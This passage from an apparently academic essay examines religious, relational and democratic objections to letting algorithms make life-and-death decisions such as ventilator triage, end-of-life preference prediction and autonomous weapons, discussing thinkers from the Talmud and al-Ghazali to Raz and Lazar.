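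He may also be moving away from just-war theory, which uses double effect. Catholic News Service's *What Pope Leo thinks about 'just war' theory* reports that the encyclical questions whether the centuries-old framework is still valid in modern warfare. That would not affect double effect in medicine, where Catholics use it to justify giving a dying patient strong painkillers that might shorten her life.

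### Kirchschlaeger on conscience

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Complexity of Ethics*, the theological ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger (2024) gives a fuller account of the conscience that machines lack. He prefers to call machines "databased systems" because they only react to data. In his view, conscience brings together what morality objectively requires and what a person experiences in a particular situation with particular people. It acts as an authority within the person before and after an action. On this account, conscience produces both a doctor's hesitation before she removes a ventilator and any remorse she feels a year later.

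Kirchschlaeger adds three arguments. The first is that morality requires freedom to choose between good and evil, which machines lack because people design them and control them from outside. The second is that responsibility also requires freedom, so machines cannot bear responsibility. The third is that human beings recognise moral rules that everyone could accept and bind themselves to those rules, whereas a learning system may set itself rules for efficiency that have no moral quality. The second argument depends on the first, so anyone who rejects the first can reject both. A critic might say that genes and upbringing also shape people from outside. Kirchschlaeger would then have to explain why being programmed rules out freedom when an upbringing does not.

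His conclusion is more permissive than Leo's. He denies that a machine can be ethical, but he wants people to program and train machines with ethical principles and to set limits on their use. He would accept a car that follows such principles, at least in theory. The argument from conscience shows at most that the car does not understand what it is doing. It rules out letting the car steer in an emergency only if a person with a conscience must be present at every grave decision. Conscience also errs, as Catholic teaching has long recognised, so a doctor may sincerely follow hers and give the ventilator to the wrong patient.

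### Whose blood is redder?

The Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 74a) tells of a man whose governor ordered him to kill someone or die. The man asked the sage Rava what to do. Rava told him to accept death, and asked why he thought his own blood was redder when the other man's might be. Jewish law lets people break almost any commandment to save a life, but the ban on murder is one of the few exceptions.

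Rava's question concerns one life against one, but the Tosefta, an early rabbinic collection, considers a case of many lives against one. If attackers surround a group of travellers and threaten to kill them all unless they hand over one person to die, the travellers must refuse, even though everyone will be killed. With ten travellers, drawing lots would give each a 9 in 10 chance of survival instead of none, but the text does not include that option. The German Ethics Commission defended crash software by arguing that it lowers everyone's risk in advance, an argument that would not have persuaded the rabbis in this case.

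If the attackers name the person they want, the travellers may hand that person over, as a town in the Bible gave up the rebel Sheba son of Bichri. In the Jerusalem Talmud, Resh Lakish allows this only if the named person deserves death, as Sheba did, while Rabbi Yohanan allows it in any case. Maimonides, the leading medieval codifier of Jewish law, sided with Resh Lakish and added that a rabbi should not give the group this ruling at the outset. A programmer cannot withhold the ruling in this way, because software needs its instructions beforehand.

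The same discussion in the Jerusalem Talmud includes a story about Rabbi Joshua ben Levi, who persuaded a wanted man to surrender so that soldiers would spare the town of Lydda. The prophet Elijah, who used to visit the rabbi, stopped coming. When he returned, the rabbi protested that he had followed the law. Elijah asked whether that was the law of the pious. So an act can be permitted even if a good person would rather not have done it, and a program that sorts actions into permitted and forbidden would not capture this.

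Rabbis have allowed hospitals to do some ranking of patients. Moshe Feinstein, a leading Orthodox authority in twentieth-century America, ruled that if two patients arrive together, the one doctors can probably cure takes priority over the one who will soon die anyway. But once the dying patient has the bed, the hospital may not take it away. The Pittsburgh policy matches the first half of this ruling, but its triage team may withdraw a ventilator from a patient who has clearly deteriorated.

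### The arrow and the car

Rabbi Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz (1878–1953), known as the Chazon Ish after his main work, imagined an arrow flying towards a crowd. A bystander can deflect it, but it will then kill one person standing to the side. Karelitz thought deflecting the arrow might be permissible. He reasoned that handing someone over to killers is a cruel act against that person, whereas deflecting an arrow is essentially an act of rescue, and the person it hits is there only by chance. He suggested that people should perhaps try to lose as few lives as possible in such a case, but he left the question open. Eliezer Waldenberg, a Jerusalem rabbi known for his rulings on medicine, later held that the bystander should do nothing.

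The Chazon Ish wrote about a case that closely resembles the trolley at the switch before Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem. J. David Bleich, an American Orthodox scholar, discussed self-driving cars in the journal *Tradition* in 2019. In the same year Daniel Nevins, a rabbi in the Conservative movement, wrote an opinion on AI for its law committee. He considered, among other questions, whether principles from Jewish law should guide machines that make life-or-death decisions.

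The case of the diverted arrow gives programmers only limited guidance. On the Chazon Ish's tentative view, a car may swerve away from five people even if it hits one, and on Waldenberg's view it should keep going. But Waldenberg's bystander can stay uninvolved, and a programmer, like Foot's tram driver, can't. She also writes her instructions before anyone is in danger, and many steps separate her from any death. Jewish law treats causing death indirectly more leniently than killing directly, which might excuse her, but it would also excuse careless programmers.

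Another rule relevant to autonomous weapons comes from the Talmud, which generally holds that someone who sends an agent to do wrong is not legally liable for the agent's act, because the agent should have obeyed God instead. One sage, Ravina, limited this rule to agents who are themselves subject to the commandments. A weapon is not subject to them, so on his reasoning its act could count as the sender's own. This reading would avoid Eggert's puzzle about machines that cause harm without having duties. The legal scholar Nadav Berman, in *Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), found that Jewish law had hardly considered such weapons, and argued against using them offensively.

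### Al-Ghazali's ship

The Muslim theologian and jurist Abu Hamid al-Ghazali (died 1111) asked when public benefit, *maslaha*, can justify killing an innocent person. In *al-Mustasfa*, his work on legal theory, he required the benefit to be necessary, certain and universal (concerning the whole Muslim community).

| Case | May they kill the innocent person? | Al-Ghazali's reason |
|---|---|---|
| An invading army uses Muslim captives as shields and will otherwise kill all the Muslims, captives included | Yes | The benefit is necessary, certain and universal |
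| Enemies inside a fortress use a Muslim as a shield | No | The attackers can do without the fortress |
| A ship will sink unless the passengers throw someone overboard | No | The passengers are a limited number of people |
| Starving people could survive by eating one of their group | No | They too are a limited number |

Al-Ghazali does care about numbers. He defends shooting at the army by saying that God's law aims to reduce killing where it cannot prevent it, and he notes that the captives would die anyway. The people on the ship would also die anyway, but he still forbids them to sacrifice anyone, and he adds that the law gives no basis for choosing the victim by lot. A ship of 100 people clearly counts as a limited number, but his conditions do not settle whether a city of a million does.

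Other jurists disagreed in both directions. Some Maliki jurists said their predecessor al-Lakhmi had allowed the passengers to draw lots, and they rejected this view. Hanafi jurists were more willing to allow archers to shoot at an enemy behind human shields, provided they aimed at the enemy. This condition resembles the doctrine of double effect because it makes the archers' intention matter.

Two legal maxims are often quoted in such discussions: necessity makes forbidden things permissible, and people should choose the lesser of two harms. Jurists limit how far these maxims permit weighing harms against benefits. A starving man may eat forbidden meat but may not kill someone for food, because one person's harm does not justify inflicting an equal harm on another.

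A strict application of al-Ghazali's conditions would forbid a car from swerving into one person to save five, because the benefit would not be universal and a forecast from sensors is rarely certain. The maxim of the lesser harm fits better if the car will hit somebody whatever it does. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023), Ezieddin Elmahjub finds support in Islamic jurisprudence for two readings of *maslaha*. One favours building AI to maximise welfare, while under the other, welfare is not the only measure of right action. A Muslim engineer could therefore defend either approach on Islamic grounds.

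In the *Skill in Means Sutra*, a Buddhist scripture, a ship's captain learns that a robber on board plans to murder 500 merchants. He kills the robber out of compassion, partly to save him from the suffering that the murders would bring him in later lives, and is willing to suffer for the killing himself. Early Buddhist texts identify karma with intention, and the captain's intention makes his act admirable. A machine that killed the robber would save the same 500 people, but it would have no compassion and would risk nothing. Buddhist groups joined Christian and Muslim ones in a 2023 statement that, according to Human Rights Watch, called for "urgent united action".

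### Reasons for people who do not believe

*Antiqua et Nova* grounds human dignity in the belief that God created people in his own image. A patient who does not believe in God can fairly ask why that belief should determine who allocates her ventilator. Among the older sources, the Tosefta discusses handing over a Jew and al-Ghazali discusses Muslim captives, so anyone who wants to apply their rules to a whole population has to extend them first.

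John Rawls thought citizens could bring religious arguments into politics as long as they eventually gave reasons that others could accept too. Francis made a similar proposal to the G7. He doubted that the world could agree on a single set of values, but thought it could find shared principles for resolving dilemmas. He cited the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 declaration, as an attempt to do so. The Vatican note also describes human rights as common ground. According to the University of Lucerne's *The Grandeur of Humanity in the Age of "AI"* (2026), Kirchschlaeger proposes basing AI on human rights and creating a United Nations agency to oversee it, and both popes have supported these ideas.

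Some of the religious reasons hold up better than others when translated into secular terms. Rava's question about whose blood is redder needs no translation, because the Talmud presents it as plain reasoning and cites no verse for it. But Joseph Karo, a sixteenth-century authority, saw that Rava's reason does not explain the rule about the travellers, since the person they refuse to hand over will die with the rest. He concluded that the sages had relied on a tradition. An outsider has little reason to follow such a rule unless somebody finds a better argument for it. Leo's claim about conscience can be restated as the secular argument that only a moral agent may decide to harm someone, but it then faces the same objections as that argument.

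Some writers reach similar conclusions without religious premises. Dirk Helbing, a computational social scientist, and Peter Seele, a business ethicist, published *Death by Algorithm?* in Project Syndicate in November 2020. Without naming utilitarianism, they criticise optimising the world by a single index, which they think leaves out too much. They also reject the trolley problem because it asks who has to die. They warn that once people accept lesser evils, someone will ask whether a car should kill a grandmother or an unemployed person. They would rather change the situation, for instance with slower driving and better brakes.

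That is good advice for a transport ministry, but it is little help to a doctor who has one ventilator tonight. Lower speed limits also involve a trade-off between safety and everyone's time. In *Beware the Trolley Zealots*, the sociologist Gil Eyal (2020) made a related criticism of the debate about how to end the pandemic, contrasting its utilitarian framing with a Judeo-Christian idea of pastoral leadership, in which a leader resembles a shepherd.

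### Lives lost to a ban

Suppose that 800 intensive care patients would die each year if a program allocated care on its own, and 900 if a doctor had to make every decision. A religious rule requiring a doctor to decide would then result in 100 more deaths a year. Singer, who rejects the idea that human life is sacred, would consider this a decisive objection to the rule unless it had some hidden benefit.

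All three traditions distinguish killing from failing to save, so believers can reply that the comparison leaves out how people die. The travellers in the Tosefta, for example, accept ten deaths rather than take part in one murder. But nobody is asking the hospital with the 100 patients to murder anyone. The doctor is trying to save as many people as possible, and the program is designed to do the same.

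The same traditions also command people to save lives. Leviticus forbids standing idly by a neighbour's blood, and the Quran compares saving one person to saving all mankind. The Vatican note presents the Good Samaritan as a model for medical staff. If the figures were reliable, a rabbi who permits breaking the Sabbath to save one life would need a strong reason to reject a program that saves 100. He might have one if the program had to take beds from patients already in them, which Feinstein forbade.

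A ban on autonomous weapons could also lead to more deaths, if Arkin is right that machines would spare more civilians than soldiers do. The religious objection is stronger here, because the weapon's purpose is to kill and the duty to rescue does not clearly apply to the people it targets. That duty does apply to civilians nearby, and a commander who refused a more accurate weapon would owe them an explanation. If Leo is right to fear that such weapons cause wars that would not otherwise happen, he could give them that explanation.

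## Objections from relational ethics

Relational ethics starts from the duties people have because of how they are related, such as a commander's duty to explain himself to the people his choice endangers. On this view, a decision about someone's life is also an act towards that person. Suppose two hospitals refuse the same man a ventilator for the same good reason. In one, the doctor who has looked after him all week makes the decision and tells his wife. In the other, a program makes it and his wife reads the result on a screen. A utilitarian would compare the effects, such as the wife's distress. A relational ethicist thinks the second hospital has also treated the man worse, even if he never learns how the decision was made.

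### Care at the bedside

Modern care ethics began with the psychologist Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982). Gilligan compared how two eleven-year-olds answered a standard test question about whether a man called Heinz should save his dying wife by stealing a drug he cannot afford. Jake said yes, because a life is worth more than money, and he described such dilemmas as "sort of like a math problem with humans". Amy suggested that Heinz talk to the druggist or borrow the money, and worried about what would happen to his wife if he went to prison. Psychologists at the time would have scored Jake's reasoning as more mature. Gilligan thought Amy had recognized, as Jake had not, that the people in the story would have to go on living with one another.

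Amy's approach is often better. A hospital with one ventilator and two patients should phone other hospitals before ranking the patients. If none can help, it faces Jake's problem and has to choose between them.

Nel Noddings, in *Caring* (1984), described care as close attention to another person's situation and a readiness to act for that person's ends. She thought caring is complete only when the other person receives it in some way. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the political theorist Joan Tronto named four qualities of good care: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. A nurse might show all four with a patient who has a breathing tube and cannot speak. She notices that he keeps looking at the door, takes responsibility for finding out why, and adjusts his sedation correctly. Then she watches how he reacts, because what would comfort her might not comfort him.

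Software could help with some aspects of care, for example by detecting pain from a rising heart rate. Tronto counts competence as part of care, so a kind nurse who gives the wrong dose has cared badly, and this gives hospitals a reason to use such software. Care ethics has more difficulty explaining what we owe strangers. Noddings wrote that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because she could not complete a caring relationship with them without neglecting people she already cared for. Most patients who compete for a ventilator are strangers to one another and to whoever wrote the rule.

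### Metz's four reasons

People often sum up ubuntu in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has written widely on ubuntu. He draws on sub-Saharan thought more generally in *African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility*, a chapter of Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021). He treats machines as tools of their makers and gives four reasons why designers should not program them to maximise total well-being.

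Metz begins with human dignity, which some African thinkers trace to a vital force from God and others to a person's place in a community. He accepts that a car may hit one pedestrian if it would otherwise hit two. But he thinks a pedestrian's dignity forbids a car carrying two critically injured passengers from running that pedestrian over, even if it could not otherwise reach the hospital in time to save them. Most people would agree. Metz says, though, that the argument works whatever gives people their dignity, so relationships play no essential part in it. Basing dignity on relationships could even weaken the argument, because a hermit might have less dignity if it depended on belonging to a particular community. Metz mentions another view that would protect the hermit, on which the relationship that matters is with the whole human species.

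His next reason is that peoples, as well as individuals, have rights. He imagines foreign powers enslaving a small African people to mine minerals for a much larger population. If enough people benefited, a utilitarian weapon would fight for the enslavers, whereas a just weapon would help the enslaved people's uprising. He is surely right that fighting for the enslavers would be wrong, but the rights of each enslaved person would support the same conclusion. "Help the oppressed" is also hard to program, because both sides in a war often believe they are resisting domination.

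Metz's argument for family priority is the most clearly relational. He thinks a household robot should by default save its owner's mother before a visitor, even if she is old and sick and the visitor is young and healthy. He also thinks a doctor who has programmed a robot to nurse a long-standing patient would be wrong to let it neglect that patient whenever another doctor's patient had marginally greater needs. The household case is plausible because the robot belongs to the family. But ventilators in a public hospital belong to everyone, and a family-first rule would favor the hospital director's relatives. Metz himself grants that officials who spend public money on their own families act unjustly.

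The last reason concerns self-sacrifice. Utilitarian impartiality forbids a hungry mother to give her food to her hungry son if she would benefit from it slightly more, but Metz thinks she may. Likewise, an officer may set a weapons system to value his own life below those of two other soldiers. But only the person making the sacrifice can permit it. A program may not take a mother's place in the queue for a ventilator on the grounds that most mothers would give it up, though she may give it up herself.

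Metz's arguments count against harm-benefit calculation, but they do not show that a person must make the final decision. Designers could write software that protects the pedestrian, puts family first at home and lets a patient give way to someone else.

### Birhane and Susienka

In *Algorithmic Injustice* (2021), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane makes the broader objection that nobody can understand people apart from their relationships and surroundings, and that designers who treat injustice as a technical fault in the data overlook its causes. She wants designers to start with the people a system is most likely to harm, and to put understanding before prediction. Suppose a triage model correctly predicts that patients from one district are more likely to die. If the hospital ranks them lower for that reason, it gives fewer ventilators to people who may be dying because their district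 has no clinic. Birhane would ask why they die more often and who benefits from sorting them this way. Her questions should influence what the hospital builds, though they will not help a doctor who needs a forecast tonight. The Pittsburgh policy's adjustment for disadvantaged neighbourhoods partly addresses these concerns.

Christine Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) is about who makes the decision. It mostly leaves aside weapons and cars and discusses judges, doctors and citizens, who already have duties to the people their decisions affect. Susienka thinks that even if an AI system always reached the same conclusions as human experts, a patient it denied life-saving treatment would still have lost something. Respect for the patient requires somebody to endorse the judgement for this particular person, knowing what it means for her life, and a doctor who only reports the system's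 answer does not do that.

This objection goes further than the claim that only a moral agent may decide to harm someone, since a conscientious stranger is a moral agent but not the patient's doctor. Susienka adds that even a machine able to bear the weight of a decision would lack the obligations that people have to one another. She also thinks people harm themselves by handing such decisions to machines. A judge who has to apply a law to one defendant after another keeps facing the question of whether the law is right, and citizens who leave public decisions to software may stop feeling responsible for their society.

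Susienka overstates her point when she writes that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case", and that she deserves a judgement about her own case rather than a report about people like her. A doctor who puts a patient's risk of dying at 20 percent also bases that estimate on other patients, and it may be the best evidence available about this one. Her claim is easier to defend if she means that somebody should also look for whatever the forecast leaves out.

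Human triage does not always meet Susienka's standard either. New York's triage officer, for example, never meets the patients. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and she would not stop people who have suffered biased treatment from choosing an AI judge. She thinks the public should discuss where people need a right to a human decision.

### Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

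Life support for an unconscious patient is a good test of these ideas because the decision is difficult even when nobody else needs the machine. Doctors usually turn to a surrogate, typically a close relative, who tries to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard ethicists call substituted judgment. The alternative is to choose what is in the patient's best interests. According to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people leave no written instructions, and those that exist often do not cover the situation that arises.

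Surrogates often misjudge what patients would want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) puts their accuracy at no more than 68 percent in most cases, even among close relatives. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls them no more reliable than chance, which seems too harsh, since random guesses on a yes-or-no question would be right only half the time. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports that surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia also seem to influence what they recommend.

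In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical predictor of patients' treatment preferences. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and the treatment they would want in various situations. A model would then use similar people's answers to estimate what an unconscious patient probably wanted. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group.

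*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed a personal version. Developers would further train a large language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records or interviews. The model might then cite an old email in which the patient wrote, about someone who could no longer communicate after a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive like that. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to critics of the proposal, stresses that the tool should be optional and that doctors and relatives should remain responsible for the decision.

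Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues used machine learning and survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to build a first predictor of whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped (*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, 2025). One model used only demographic data, another used data likely to be in health records, and a third added information about personal preferences. All three predicted participants' wishes more accurately than their own partners did, and accuracy reached 70.6 percent. That result is modest, because if 65 percent of people want resuscitation, a program that always answers yes will be right 65 percent of the time.

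Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tested a language model in a smaller pilot in Singapore, reported in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. Fifteen people entered their values and considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each, they chose for or against resuscitation before seeing the model's recommendation. They agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations, or 86.7 percent, and NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* quotes this figure for an early prototype. But in nine of those 65 cases, the person had first chosen the opposite and switched after reading the model's reasons. The model therefore matched only 56 first choices, or 75 percent. The other nine cases may reflect good advice or undue influence, but they are not successful predictions, and an unconscious patient could not read the model's reasons and switch.

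Earp and colleagues hope to reach about 85 percent accuracy. They cite an experiment in which language models used interviews with 1,052 people to imitate their answers to a social survey. The experiment's 85 percent is the share of answers the models matched, divided by the share that people themselves repeated two weeks later. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers, a model with that score matches 68 percent (0.85 × 80), which is no better than the usual figure for relatives.

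Testing such tools on real patients is harder. *Should an AI copy of you help decide* describes a project at Harborview, a Seattle hospital, that was still mostly conceptual in 2025. The researcher in charge can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later say whether it was right. His results will therefore leave out everyone who dies, including patients who die because someone stopped their treatment.

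### When the prediction is right

In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, published a year before their own predictor appeared, Starke and Jox (2024) argue that even an accurate prediction may fail to respect the patient, because it can be right by luck. They say that respecting someone's autonomy means understanding and applying that person's own reasons. In their view, this requires experience of the person, and only another autonomous agent can fully do it.

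Earp and colleagues reply that if a grandfather did not want treatment in a coma with less than a 25 percent chance of full mental recovery, it helps to know this even if nobody understands why. This is convincing when the patient had a settled preference, but less so for the roughly 30 percent of patients who, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, change their preferences unpredictably. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that some experiences change what a person values, so no forecast can settle beforehand what living with the result will mean. If a patient never formed a view about life on a ventilator, a predictor has no preference to find, and somebody has to decide for her. No later check can show whether the decision was correct, so, as Starke and Jox point out, whoever made it has to live with the responsibility.

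Patients may also care who decides. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* combined four studies and estimated that 54 percent of patients preferred to leave decisions to their surrogates. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 17 to 90 percent, because one study found 2 percent while the others found more than 57. Still, some patients clearly want this. If a woman wants her daughter to decide, a program that correctly predicts her view of ventilators does not fulfil that wish.

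The decision also matters to the daughter, who may see it as one of the last things she can do for her mother. It can also be a terrible burden, and Earp and colleagues think a prediction could comfort relatives who feel that everything depends on them. Starke and Jox see a danger in that comfort: "decision making is so much easier if a machine does it for you." Both could be right, since the daughter could use the prediction well, to think harder about her mother, or badly, to avoid thinking.

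### What a formula can leave to people

Relationships protect some people much better than others. Six of the 15 participants in the Singapore pilot could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. A predictor may give doctors the only personal information they have about such patients. In triage, a patient whose son argues with the staff may get a ventilator that a patient with no visitors needs more. Tronto could answer that neglecting the lonely patient is a failure of attentiveness. This is a good answer, but it requires staff to pay equal attention to everyone, which is an impartial principle.

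Patients may also prefer a more accurate program to a human decider. If relatives choose correctly for 68 patients in 100 and a program does so for 85, 17 more patients in every 100 get the treatment they wanted. Someone could reasonably state in writing, while she is well, that she wants the program to decide. Susienka would let people choose an AI judge, so she would probably have to accept this too. On that view, patients have a claim to a human decision but can give it up.

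When treatment is scarce, a hospital can also have a formula rank the patients while staff examine them, explain the result and care for those who do not get the treatment. Relational ethics itself offers a reason to divide the work this way. A doctor with two patients who need the same ventilator owes loyalty to both, and she cannot fully act for the one she ranks lower. If a common rule ranks them, she can keep acting for both. The relational claim that someone close to the patients must choose between them therefore fails here.

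The other claims are compatible with using a formula. Somebody who pays attention to the patient has to supply the formula's inputs and notice what it leaves out. Designers should still begin, as Birhane asks, with the people most likely to lose out under the rule, because kindness at the bedside cannot fix a bad rule. The family should hear the result from a person who understands it and is prepared to defend it. A doctor who disagrees with the rule cannot honestly endorse it, but she can say that she disagrees, explain why the hospital uses one rule for everybody, and stay with the patient. A hospital that refuses someone a ventilator still owes him company and relief from breathlessness.

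Dividing the work this way makes less sense when nobody else needs the machine, because there are no competing claims for a formula to settle. A predictor can then provide evidence for relatives to compare with what they remember of the patient. The case for letting the predictor decide alone is strongest for patients who asked for this in advance. A patient with nobody to speak for him may need the prediction most, but he also needs a doctor or nurse to question it on his behalf, as a relative would.

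## Public authorisation as a source of legitimacy

Staff who question a prediction on a patient's behalf still work under rules that someone else made. Suppose a hospital has accurate software and kind, attentive doctors, but its chief executive chose the triage rule alone and keeps it secret. Some political philosophers would say the rule is illegitimate, however many lives it saves. In their view, the public affected by a rule about who lives must authorise it, through procedures that are fair, open and possible to challenge.

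### Raz's test for authority

The main rival to this view comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. He thought that one person normally has authority over another if the second will act better on the reasons she already has by obeying the first than by deciding for herself. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, illustrates this test with Andy, a patient who knows nothing about medicine. Andy has reason to take whatever drug will best help him recover, and he is more likely to take it if he obeys his doctor, Eboo. Eboo therefore has authority over him on which drugs to take. She may even have authority over Dave, a patient who is a slightly better doctor than she is, if worry about his illness clouds his judgement.

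Authority of this kind is stronger than advice. A legitimate instruction replaces some of the reasons it rests on, so its recipient should not weigh those reasons again. Suppose a doctor wants to give the ventilator to whichever patient will benefit most. She chooses correctly in 70 cases out of 100 on her own and in 85 if she follows a program. The program passes Raz's test for her, and if she overrules it on a hunch, she will probably introduce more errors than she corrects.

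It is less clear that the program passes Raz's test for the patient who is not chosen. Raz could say that this patient has moral reasons to respect other people's claims, and that the program helps him act on them. But people disagree about what those reasons are. If he thinks hospitals should hold a lottery rather than save the most lives, even a perfect forecast of survival can't guide him.

Raz also held that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Opaque software could meet the condition for forecasts if its record were published, just as Andy can trust Eboo without understanding pharmacology. But no such record could show that the software gives the right weight to a year of life.

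*Against Deference to Authority* disputes the claim that instructions replace reasons. It argues that if good outcomes justify obedience, they justify an automatic habit of obeying that people can break, not full deference. A doctor with that habit would normally follow the program but would stop if she noticed that someone had entered the wrong blood test. Raz's theory may allow this too, since Hershovitz notes that a clearly mistaken order may not bind anyone.

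In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz revised parts of his account and defended the rest. The revised account also requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself. This would explain why a gifted investor has no right to take over a friend's finances. It does not support an objection to triage software, because a doctor's freedom to choose between patients is hardly more important than choosing well.

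### The democratic objection

Hershovitz objects that Raz's test looks only at the content of instructions and ignores how anyone arrived at them. That is reasonable in medicine, where a patient need not care whether the doctor read the research herself or asked a colleague. But people do object when a government makes a good law behind closed doors, because they had no chance to follow the argument or take part in it. Moral experts are also harder to identify than medical ones, so nobody has a strong claim to settle moral questions for everyone else.

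The philosopher John Danaher applied a similar argument to software in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) ("algocracy" means rule by algorithm). He drew on David Estlund's argument against rule by experts, that knowing the right answer does not give anyone the right to rule. Danaher thought that public decisions need procedures people can understand and take part in, and he feared that the most useful algorithms would allow neither. He considered resisting such systems and accommodating them, for instance with human reviewers, but doubted that either would be enough. His worry applies much less to a points table.

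Stone and Mittelstadt compare three ways in which the people behind an automated system might gain the right to use it. The first is consent, which must be informed and voluntary. Few patients could understand the software, and someone who urgently needs a ventilator cannot look for a hospital that doesn't use the system. Poorer people usually have the fewest alternatives, so they would be the most likely to be subject to a system they never freely accepted.

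Public reason is Rawls's idea that the basic rules of a society need a justification that no reasonable citizen would reject. It may rule out ranking patients by religion. But Stone and Mittelstadt think it is too general to settle questions on which reasonable people differ, such as how many wrong refusals a hospital should accept to avoid one wrong admission.

Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives each citizen equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Voters can authorise a system without designing its software. Parliaments decide who may sell insurance and forbid some kinds of discrimination, but they don't set individual premiums. A legislature could likewise set the aims of a triage system and leave the engineering to experts. No real democracy gives everyone equal influence, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as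 a matter of degree.

This division of labour is sensible, but a legislature could easily delegate too much. If it lets the vendor choose which kind of survival to predict, it has authorised the software without deciding its purpose.

Voters may also choose badly. If they authorise a lottery that saves 60 patients when a program would have saved 80, a utilitarian will ask what justifies the 20 additional deaths. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that legitimate power, in theory, requires tolerating some inefficiency. Raz himself valued democracy mainly because he thought it tends to produce good decisions, and on that view 20 avoidable deaths would count heavily against the lottery.

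### What the public must be able to find out

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks what citizens need to know before they can authorise anything. He imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The passer-by cannot tell whether the order comes from a constable, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any authority. As with consent, people cannot give authorisation to something hidden from them, or withdraw it if they do not know whether it is still in force.

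Lazar therefore thinks those who govern with algorithms must be able to explain their systems well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether they are using their power properly. Citizens do not need every technical detail. For triage, they would probably need to know what the software predicts, how it turns those predictions into priorities, who approved it and how its results differ between groups.

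Unusually, Lazar thinks this explanation is owed mainly to the political community and only partly to the patient. A man rightly refused a ventilator under a secret rule may have no complaint about the result, but all his fellow citizens can complain that someone took a power they never granted. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he adds that the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more important it is that the authority to run it comes from them.

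People must also be able to challenge decisions. In *Automating Justice*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) think software can help with this, although they want it to support human decisions, not replace them. They work on a system that helps committees decide which researchers may use genetic data by putting requests and conditions into a standard form. Applicants can then predict a refusal and see what to appeal against. A refused researcher can wait a month for an appeal, but a patient who cannot breathe has only minutes. In triage, a quick check can catch a wrong score, but people have to challenge the rule itself before the emergency, or afterwards for future patients.

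### Is there a core that nobody may delegate?

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, go further than Lazar and argue that some public decisions belong to a "non-delegable core", which no government may hand to an algorithm even with the public's approval and however well the algorithm performs. A decision belongs to the core if it involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. A human must take part in making such a decision, not merely review the output later. Triage in a public hospital and military strikes would both seem to qualify.

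They think legitimate authority must end with somebody whom the public can blame, overrule or dismiss, and that an algorithm cannot fill that role, even though they accept that it may be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. Having a second algorithm check the first does not help, because the public cannot hold the second one accountable either. They also warn that the better a system performs, the harder it becomes for an official to disagree with it. Their example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent people automated demands to repay welfare benefits. The government gradually removed human review, hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

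One reply is that people make the decision when they write the rules. Engin and colleagues answer that the people who write a rule have not decided cases they could not foresee. That is a good answer for decisions that need unforeseeable moral judgement, but a decision belongs in the core if it meets any one of the four criteria. An irreversible decision can still follow from a simple rule that the people who wrote it understood completely.

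Lotteries are a difficult case for the theory. In 1969 the United States drew birthdays at random to decide the order in which it would conscript young men for the war in Vietnam. The draft was coercive, and for many it was irreversible, yet no official chose the men individually. People objected strongly to the war and to the exemptions, but the draft would hardly have been more legitimate if officials had picked each man themselves. If Engin and colleagues say that the politicians who set up the lottery answered for it, a health minister could answer for a triage formula in the same way. They themselves describe how ministers traditionally answered for every decision made under their authority, though they never saw most of them.

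Having a person in the room also does not satisfy the theory. A triage officer who must follow the table takes part in every decision but cannot change any of them. Engin and colleagues would probably call that presence nominal, which suggests that they care about whether somebody has the power to alter the result. Their argument supports naming a person who answers for the rule and giving someone the power to depart from it in unforeseen cases, but it does not show that a person must make each irreversible decision individually.

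### Savulescu's collective reflective equilibrium

A legislature that wants a ventilator rule reflecting its citizens' values could use the method proposed in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025). The method builds on Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their judgements about particular cases with general principles and revise either until the two fit. Savulescu takes the judgements from the public, through surveys, interviews or citizens' juries, and compares them with several moral theories.

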